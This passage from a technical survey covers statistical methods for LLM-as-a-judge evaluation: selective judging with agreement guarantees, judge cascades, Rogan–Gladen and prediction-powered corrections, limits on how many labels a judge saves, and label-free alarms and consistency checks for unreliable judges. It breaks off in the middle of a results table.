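The methods so far give a verdict on every item, even if it is a tie. In selective judging, the judge can leave an item undecided. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version that guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. The tester sets the rate, such as 90%, and the judge decides only the pairs on which it is confident enough to meet it.

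The method first needs a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that judges' own probabilities were too high, so they had the judge imitate several human annotators. The prompt shows five pairs with one annotator's choices, and the judge predicts that person's choice on a new pair. It then does the same with examples from four other annotators. If the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 90% and 40%, the judge picks A with a confidence of 74%, their average. On chatbot answers, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to about 10 percentage points.

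The tester then sets a threshold using about 500 pairs that people have labelled. Starting with a very strict threshold, the tester counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, using a formula that sets the limit too low at most 10% of the time. The tester lowers the threshold in small steps, repeating the calculation, and keeps the last threshold before the limit exceeds the allowed rate.

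Suppose the tester allows 10% disagreement. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so this threshold passes. At 0.8, it accepts 300 pairs and disagrees on 27, or 9%. The upper limit is about 11.5%, so this threshold fails even though the observed rate is below 10%. This caution is necessary because when Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed rate alone, the threshold missed the target in about half of 1,000 trials.

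### Handing over to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues also used several judges in sequence to reduce the number of calls to the most expensive one. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the labelled pairs that the earlier judges did not decide. The method divides the total 10% risk of a bad threshold equally among the judges. If no judge is confident enough, the pair remains undecided.

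| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Trials that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Pairs decided | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Pairs left undecided | 44.3% | 36.8% |
| Share of decided pairs that needed GPT-4 Turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |

On a third dataset, which allowed ties, the judges decided only 42.6% of the pairs even with a target of 80%. This fits the earlier evidence that judges and people often disagree about whether two answers differ in quality.

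Imitating five annotators also takes many model calls, so on the chatbot answers the full method cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. With one imitated annotator, the method cost 34% less than asking GPT-4 Turbo, and the share of decided pairs fell only slightly, to 60.9%.

People also find the undecided pairs harder, and on a sample of the chatbot pairs, human annotators agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on undecided pairs and 90.2% on decided ones. A score based only on the decided pairs can therefore mislead. Suppose model A beats model B in 42 of 60 clear pairs and 20 of 40 close ones. Its true win rate is 62%, but if the judge leaves the close pairs undecided, the reported rate is 70%. To avoid this, the tester needs a person to judge the undecided pairs, or at least a random sample of them.

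### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if future pairs come from the same population as the labelled ones. A new subject, a different type of user or a new version of the judge can break this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting the thresholds on answers from some models and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials, but with a target of 85% it decided only 55.4% of the pairs, down from 63.2%. All the answers came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Switching to answers from models trained to persuade a judge, as in Zhou's experiments, would be a much larger change.

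The guarantee also covers only the average over all decided pairs. For example, if 80% of them are everyday chat and the judge agrees with people on 95% of those, it can reach 90% agreement overall while agreeing on only 70% of the rest, which might all be maths.

Badshah and colleagues use a less cautious rule, with confidence based on the average over both orders. For an error limit of 10%, each correct accepted verdict on the labelled pairs adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The rule selects the loosest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1 point. With 200 accepted verdicts, up to 19 can be wrong (18.1 − 17.1 = 1), whereas Jung and colleagues' rule would reject that threshold because its upper limit on the error rate is about 13%. The less cautious rule has a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate below 10% on average over many possible sets of labelled pairs, but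 a particular set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate.

Badshah and colleagues measured error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% with this rule. The share of pairs decided ranged from 24.6%, for a small Qwen judge on MT-Bench, to 98.3%, for a larger one on RewardBench. A weak judge can thus satisfy the guarantee while leaving most pairs undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes how to decide more items by putting uncertain ones through a second form of evaluation before the judge abstains.

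### Escalation with current models

Newer systems often let the stronger judge decide every item it receives, so nothing stays undecided. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, the inexpensive judge mentioned earlier, which returns a verdict and its probabilities but no text. They kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest, 31% of 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

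The saving was smaller on harder material. On 570 pairs from two new sets, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, it passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved about a quarter of the cost. Each new kind of task also needed its own labels to set the threshold. With about 100 labels, a cautious rule like Jung and colleagues' reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

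Escalation fails when the first judge is confident and wrong. Jev's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose without a reference answer, every language model that Li and colleagues tested was confident but scored close to chance.

A stronger judge would not necessarily catch these mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, systems that started with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven datasets. But the language models shared nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes, so sending them those items too would have corrected very few. Finding such mistakes requires a person or a trusted reference answer, and the check has to include verdicts on which every judge was confident.

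## Correcting benchmark scores with a small set of human labels

A tester who needs only a model's overall score does not have to correct each wrong verdict. If people mark a few hundred of the answers that the judge has marked, the tester can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and remove the expected effect of those errors from the score. The answers marked by both people and the judge form the calibration set.

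### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. As in the chemistry test, the raw score combines the correct answers that the judge accepts with the incorrect ones that it accepts by mistake. On average, it is

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.7. Then p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), or 0.3 + 0.6θ, and a raw score of 60% means a true accuracy of 50%. Solving for θ gives the general correction:

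θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J statistic. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models.

With this judge, the raw score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above that. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets a raw score of 60%, and a model at 95% gets 87%. The correction can also produce impossible values. A raw score of 25% becomes −8%, which means the estimated error rates are wrong or the sample of answers was unlucky.

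### The margin of error

The tester knows p only from n test answers, and knows the judge's error rates only from m1 correct and m0 incorrect answers in the calibration set. All three estimates add uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

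Suppose the judge in the example marks 1,000 answers, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The corrected score is 50%, give or take 10 points. Without the correction, the score would be 60%, give or take 3 points, and the true value would be well outside that range. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

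Collecting more verdicts from the judge barely reduces the uncertainty. Even with unlimited test answers, the margin of error in the example shrinks only from 10 points to 9, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 calibration items give an interval less than 10 points wide. It uses the same judge, a test of unlimited size and a raw score of 30%. This case is unusually favourable because 30% is the score this judge gives a model with no correct answers. The corrected accuracy is therefore 0, and the half of the interval below 0 is cut off. Even so, their formula appears to require about 180 items of each kind, or 360 in total. At a raw score of 60%, it requires roughly 640.

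A better mix of labels can shorten the interval. Their rule of thumb is

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √r

where r is the judge's error rate on incorrect answers divided by its error rate on correct ones. In the example r is 3. At a raw score of 60%, the rule suggests a nearly even split. At 80%, it suggests 60 incorrect and 140 correct answers, since most of the test then consists of correct answers. The tester begins with about 10 answers of each kind to get a first estimate of r.

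Nobody knows which answers are correct until a person has marked them. A tester can pick from answers that people marked for an earlier test. But choosing new answers by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates that the calibration set is meant to measure, unless the calculation accounts for how the answers were chosen.

Lee and colleagues also tried the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs, and a tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and the intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to tell apart models of similar quality.

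### When to skip the judge

The tester could also use the 200 human labels to estimate the model's accuracy directly, without the judge. If the labeled answers are chosen at random, the margin of error in the example is about 7 points, smaller than the 9 points from the correction with unlimited judge verdicts.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, or a J of 0.71. Even then, the correction helps only when the model's true accuracy is in the middle of the range, which is between about 17% and 83% when both rates are 90%.

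None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human score instead and uses the judge to adjust it:

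estimate = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judge's score on the test − judge's score on the calibration set)

Suppose people mark 200 randomly chosen answers and find 55% correct. The judge accepts 64% of those answers but only 60% of all answers in the test, which suggests that the sampled answers are slightly better than the rest. The original method sets λ to 1, so it subtracts the full 4-point difference from 55% and estimates that 51% of all answers are correct.

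A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. When the test is very large, this λ is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. For the judge in the example, λ is 0.625 and the estimate becomes 52.5%. If the judge is no better than chance, J and λ are both 0, and PPI++ returns the human score. A bad judge therefore adds little noise to PPI++ but can make the Rogan–Gladen estimate useless.

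These are the margins of error for the example, with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 5.5 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, as it does in this example. It also uses a general theory of statistical efficiency to derive an estimator that is equivalent to PPI++ when every answer is either right or wrong.

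### When the labels come from a different test

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance, because people often label a calibration set once and reuse it for many tests. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier test on which the model was right 75% of the time. The judge's errors cancelled out on that test, so it also accepted 75% of the answers. On the new test, the model is right 50% of the time and the judge accepts 60%. PPI with λ = 1 gives 60%, because the human and judge scores on the old answers are equal and so the correction is zero. PPI++ gives about 66%, because it relies more on the old human score. Rogan–Gladen gives the true value, 50%.

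Rogan–Gladen works here because it assumes only that the judge accepts the same share of correct answers, and the same share of incorrect ones, in the calibration set and the test set. PPI also needs the mix of correct and incorrect answers to be the same in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set.

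The judge's error rates may also change from test to test, for example because the new answers are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a tester who knows the cause, such as length, estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group's score and then average the results. The correction also works with more than two grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve a different one. Either extension leaves fewer human labels for estimating each error rate.

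*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the two methods can reduce to the same formula. If PPI++ has to use labels from one model to score another, and the judge's error rates are the same for both, the only λ that gives the right answer on average is 1/J, which makes PPI++ identical to Rogan–Gladen. In the example above, both give 75% + (60% − 75%)/0.6 = 50%. PPI++ therefore has an advantage only when people label answers from the model and test being scored, and Rogan–Gladen saves labels only when the judge's error rates carry over from the labelled answers.

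### How a correction can reverse a comparison

A judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades, as the work on self-preference and preference leakage showed. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 50% and model B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model, but it rejects 70% of A's wrong answers and 80% of B's (specificities of 0.7 and 0.8), perhaps because B's mistakes are easier to spot.

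| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Raw score | 60% | 58.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 47.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 50% | 55% |

The raw scores put the models in the wrong order, 1.5 points apart. Correcting both models with A's error rates widens this false gap to 2.5 points, because the formula divides the difference between the raw scores by J. More labels for A would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

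Fiedler gives a formula for this error. If the judge has sensitivity q1 and specificity q0 on the model being corrected, and the tester borrows another model's error rates, then

error = [θ × (q1 − borrowed q1) − (1 − θ) × (q0 − borrowed q0)] / borrowed J

For model B this is (0 − 0.45 × 0.1)/0.6, or −7.5 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values (ΔJ), all with confidence intervals. A low J means any corrected score is unstable. A ΔJ clearly different from zero means the models should not share a calibration set.

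A ΔJ near zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In the example, J is 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each model, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.15, so a typical interval would include zero even though sharing reverses the ranking. The check also takes nearly as many labels as separate calibration, because it needs them from both models. But later tests can reuse the error rates once they have proved stable for a judge and a set of models.

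### Mathematics and biology in MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true accuracy. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, and each column heading names the judge.

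| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
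| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In mathematics the models were practically tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction both gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. The diagnostics gave no clear warning, since the interval for ΔJ included zero with both Mistral Large (−0.25 to 0.02) and Gemma 4 (−0.14 to 0.08). PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and came close to the truth.

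In biology, ΔJ was −0.29 with one judge and −0.35 with the other, and both intervals were well away from zero, a clear sign that a shared correction was unsafe. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction turned a true lead of 4.8 points into an apparent deficit of up to 33. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

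The judges' instructions may partly explain the low J values in biology. Judges were supposed to accept reasoning only if it was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key contains only the final letter. A judge that followed its instructions and rejected a lucky guess at the correct letter would therefore be marked wrong.

PPI++ identified the better model in biology but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. Most of that error probably came from the calibration set rather than the judges. Fiedler's published error rates fit a calibration set of 239 questions on which Gemma 3 answered 193 correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of nearly 13 points. The random split seems to have made this set unrepresentative, and PPI++ relies heavily on the human labels when J is low.

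A judge can also get a comparison right by accident. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by almost 40 points, yet its raw scores put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. Someone who checked only the difference would have thought the judge was very accurate.

Fiedler advises testers to state whether a score is raw or corrected, which model the calibration labels come from and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If J is low or ΔJ is large, they should make a weaker claim instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most convenient answer.

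### Calibrating on several models

Labelling answers from several models shows how much a judge's error rates vary. For *Beyond Consensus* (2025), AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, labelled feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote the feedback, and each judged the feedback from all fourteen. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Such a judge has a J of about 0.2, so a true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to about 2 in its scores.

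Staff marked the feedback of six models by hand. The researchers then used regression to estimate each judge's error rates from the marked sets, and worked out what share of valid feedback from a new model would best explain all the judges' verdicts on it. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* compares the largest errors:

| Method | Largest error in a model's score |
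|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Reject if at least 4 of the 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five marked sets | 1.2 points |

An error of 1.2 points is small for judges this lenient. The method still assumes that the judges treat a new model much as they treated the earlier ones, an assumption that failed in biology. Five models support that assumption better than one, but only six sets were marked, which left few models to test it on. The five sets took about 200 hours of human work, roughly 40 per model, so the method saves work only if many more models are scored on the same test. The researchers have not tried it outside programming feedback.

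### When only a range for the judge's errors is known

Sometimes a tester has no labels for the current test but knows roughly how good the judge is. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75. Under the Rogan–Gladen formula, a raw score of 60% could then come from any true accuracy between 42% and 58%. An uncertainty of ±5 points in both sensitivity and specificity becomes about ±8 points in the corrected score, before counting sampling error.

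Such ranges are more useful when combined with some human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy and judge error rates that make all the observed marks most probable, while keeping the error rates within set limits. The limits prevent a small, unrepresentative calibration set from producing implausible error rates. They can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they were calculated from the human labels, as the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability.

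The limits reduce the variance but introduce a bias if they exclude the true rates. With few labels, the lower variance usually matters more. As the number of labels grows, the variance of every method shrinks but any bias from the limits remains, so an estimator without limits eventually does better. When failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate affect the estimate most. If 5% of answers are failures, such an error shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the rate at which the judge catches failures.

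The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, on one set of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers. About 10% more labels would give a similar reduction. When labels were scarce, grouping the comments and answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group raised the reduction to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the chatbot answers. Using the same labels to set the limits and to estimate the score worked in practice, though the paper's theory doesn't cover it.

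### Certifying that a model fails rarely enough

A company may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that limits the risk of approving a model whose failure rate is too high.

Suppose the limit on unsafe answers is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. If 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, the judge flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%, of all its answers. The model should pass only if the judge flags less than that, with an allowance for chance. With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 10 unsafe and 90 safe answers, keeping the risk of a false pass at 5% lowers the cut-off to about 9.7%. A model then has an even chance of passing if roughly 5.6% of its answers are unsafe.

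If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 12.9%, and a model with a failure rate of 9.3% would have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". It arises because the tester has only 100 labels to measure the judge, and 10,000 verdicts from the judge don't reduce it.

In this example, the judge adds almost nothing, because a test based on the 100 human labels alone would pass a model with at most five failures, which is nearly the same standard. Feng and colleagues prove that their test beats human labels alone only if the judge is good enough, and that the required quality rises as the model becomes safer. In their experiments, tests based on PPI usually approved more of the models that deserved to pass, under the same limit on false approvals. Their own test has the advantage of showing which of the judge's two error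 rates is causing the problem.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any correction of this kind could save. They first proved that when every mark is right or wrong, no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Its benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the human ones:

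effective number of labels ≤ actual number of labels / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge in the main example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320.

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it assesses. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

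This happens because a strong model makes few mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time and the judge is right about 90% of the model's answers, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. In the worst case, the judge accepts every answer, which gives 90% agreement but no information. A much better judge with the same agreement would catch every wrong answer and reject one correct answer in nine. Even with that judge, 200 human labels would be only as informative as 360 labels alone.

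The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The tester wants an estimate that is right on average, whatever the judge's biases.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.
- Nothing is known about the judge beyond what the sample shows.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, so that the two accuracies are comparable.

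Several methods in this section avoid one of these assumptions. Reusing error rates from earlier models brings in outside information but risks reversing a comparison. Shen and colleagues' limits on the error rates introduce a small bias. A judge that has a reference answer or can run code may have a much easier task than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving is a factor of four instead of two, at least for PPI++.

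Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the factor-of-two limit still holds for PPI++ if the judge's accuracy, suitably redefined, is no higher than the model's. In tests on MMLU with yes-or-no marks, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor never exceeded two. Newer judges are far more capable, but so are the models that developers most want to assess, and the theorem depends only on how judge and model compare.

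Without correction, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could still score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. That level of agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

### Choosing which answers people label

The labels go further if the tester carefully chooses which answers people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimated how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. They first had other models score every answer and calculated the judge's correlation with them. They then drew 20 random samples of the answers and had people label the sample in which this correlation was closest to its value on the full set.

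Compared with labelling a single random sample, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. It saved about $1,000 on one medical dataset, where expert time is expensive. The method works only if samples that are typical of how models agree with each other are also typical of how the judge agrees with people, and shared errors could weaken that link. It measures correlation, so it doesn't provide the sensitivity and specificity needed for a Rogan–Gladen correction.

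The saving can be much larger when the tester compares two versions of the same model. If both give the same answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, those questions can't affect the difference between their scores. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes buying human labels only for the other 100. A judge can help choose which of those to label first, such as those where the new version looks worse, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected. The calculation adjusts for those chances, so the result stays valid even if a biased judge wastes some labels. The method suits answers that a program can compare, such as multiple-choice letters, because two versions of a model will rarely write identical essays.

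## Detecting bad judges without an answer key

Every correction described so far needs at least a few human labels, but some testers have none, because experts cost too much or nobody available can mark the answers. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (2025) gives medicine and languages with few speakers as examples, and tests a method that needs no labels on judges of West Frisian.

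Without an answer key, a second judge model can check the first, but the second can also be wrong, so it needs a third, and so on. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) calls this an infinite monitoring chain in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. Ending the chain takes evidence other than another judge's verdict, such as a human label, a program's output or a rule of logic that holds for any judge.

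Logic alone can show that some judges are bad. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 responses right or wrong, and disagree on 30. One of them is mistaken on each of those 30, so they make at least 30 errors in total, and at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more. A tester who needs both judges to be more than 85% accurate therefore knows that at least one isn't, without reading any of the responses.

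The two judges may both be right on all 70 items they agree on, or both wrong on all 70, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If they had agreed on all 100, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The hardest case for any label-free method is therefore when all the judges agree and are wrong, which does happen because judge models share many of their errors.

### An alarm based on counts

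Corrada-Emmanuel applies the same logic to tests with more than two labels, such as a pairwise test where a judge can answer "a", "b" or "tie". The tester sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on each label separately, so a judge can't pass by calling everything a tie.

For every possible count of true labels, a program then checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement. With 25 comparisons there are 351 possible counts, such as 8 "a", 9 "b" and 8 ties. A judge that answered "tie" three times can be right about at most three ties, so if there were eight, its accuracy on ties would be at most 38%. If no count allows every judge to meet the requirement, the alarm sounds.

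Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The two graders were GPT-4 and the majority vote of MT-Bench's own researchers. The first three columns show how often each combination of verdicts occurred. The last column is an answer key made up to test the alarm.

| First grader | Second grader | Comparisons | Possible true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | b |
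| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | a | 1 | tie |
| tie | b | 6 | b |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

The first grader answered "a" 5 times, "b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. The second answered "a" 4 times, "b" 18 times and "tie" 3 times.

Corrada-Emmanuel mistakenly reports that the alarm sounds when the requirement is more than 50% accuracy on each label. The key in the last column has 3 "a" items, 18 "b" items and 4 ties. By this key, the first grader is right on all 3 "a" items, 10 of the 18 "b" items (56%) and all 4 ties. The second grader is right on all the "a" and "b" items and 3 of the 4 ties. Both are above 50% on every label, so the alarm must not sound. A follow-up paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), gives the threshold as 46%, which the same key also disproves.

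The alarm does sound at 70%. The second grader answered "a" only 4 times, so there can be at most 5 true "a" labels, because 4 out of 6 would be only 67%. The first grader answered "b" 10 times, so there can be at most 14 true "b" labels. The second grader answered "tie" 3 times, so there can be at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to 23 labels, but there are 25 comparisons, so no answer key lets both graders pass. The exact threshold is two thirds, because a key with 6 "a", 15 "b" and 4 ties lets both graders reach it.

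The alarm can miss graders that are usually wrong on one label. By majority vote, human experts labeled 4 items "a", 14 "b" and 7 ties. The first grader was right on only 25% of the "a" items and the second on only 14% of the ties, yet an alarm set at 50% would not have sounded.

When the alarm sounds, at least one judge has failed, provided a correct answer key exists for the test. The alarm doesn't show which judge failed. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which signals a problem without showing the cause.

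Two judges can also disagree on individual comparisons and still have the same totals. Suppose two judges mark 20 comparisons, and each answers "a" ten times and "tie" ten times. If one answers "a" exactly where the other answers "tie", their totals are identical, but at most one of them is right on each comparison, so at least one judge is wrong on at least 10. A stricter version of the alarm would catch this by comparing the verdicts item by item. For the 25 MT-Bench comparisons, it gives the same threshold of two thirds.

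The same logic applies to the people who write answer keys. Two experts who disagree on 20 of 100 items can't both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who publishes a key based on expert votes should also report the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

If every judge gives the same wrong verdicts, they all score 100% against an answer key that matches those verdicts, so the alarm never goes off, whatever score is required.

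### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The alarm can show that a panel contains a bad judge, but estimating each judge's accuracy takes a further assumption. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for the NTQR software package, compares two common assumptions on real verdicts. Three models of the GPT-4 Turbo generation reported whether each of 281 arithmetic solutions by PaLM 2, an older Google model, contained a mistake; 237 actually did.

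| Judge | Faulty solutions caught | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 9% | 86% |
| Mistral Large | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 48% |

The counts alone would set off the alarm. Gemini Pro and Mistral Large each labeled 27 solutions faulty, and GPT-4 Turbo labeled only 47 correct. If all three judges were at least 50% accurate on both faulty and correct solutions, there could be at most 54 faulty solutions and 94 correct ones, or 148 in total, far fewer than the actual 281. The same counts would set off the alarm for any required accuracy above about 26%.

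One way to estimate each judge's accuracy is to assume that the majority verdict is right. Under that assumption, Mistral Large appears to catch 58% of the faulty solutions, about five times its true rate. The majority verdict was right on only 83 of the 281 solutions, because two of the three judges hardly ever reported a mistake.

The other assumption is that the judges make their errors independently. Two judges would then agree more often than chance only to the extent that both recognise the truth. Let c₁₂ be the rate at which judges 1 and 2 both report a mistake, minus the rate expected by chance. If a share θ of the solutions is faulty, then

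c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the judges' values of Youden's J. With a third judge, θ cancels out and J₁/J₂ = c₁₃/c₂₃, so the verdicts alone show how good the judges are relative to each other. The rate at which all three report a mistake then supplies the remaining information, except that there are always two mirror-image solutions.

NTQR finds two possible solutions, one in which 78% of PaLM 2's answers are faulty and one in which 22% are. It used the known true labels to pick the first. A tester without labels would also have to assume something like "most of the judges are better than chance", which happens to give the right choice here.

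The estimates for Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo were within about 5 points of the truth. The method estimated that Mistral Large accepted 103.6% of the correct solutions, which is impossible. NTQR presents this as an advantage, because an impossible estimate shows that the errors were not fully independent. The majority method's estimate was much further off but showed no such sign of a problem. However, dependent errors can also produce plausible estimates, so this check doesn't always detect them.

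Assuming that judges err independently is risky because shared errors raise c₁₂ just as accuracy does. If the judges agree on everything, the method allows only two solutions, that they are all perfect or that they are all always wrong, and assuming that most are better than chance leaves "all perfect". Even these three judges, whose errors were unusually close to independent, gave 42 unanimous verdicts, of which 23 were wrong.

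### Contradictions in a judge's own verdicts

A single judge can also contradict itself. It may change its verdict when two answers swap places, or it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test for both kinds of contradiction.

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. A full run on one set takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with an inexpensive judge.

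The first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Feng and colleagues also checked how often a judge's choice between two answers matched the scores it gave them separately. These are the results for four of the 13 judges:

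| Judge | Contradictions after swapping, easy set | Contradictions after swapping, hard set | Verdicts to change, hard set | Choices that match scores, hard set |
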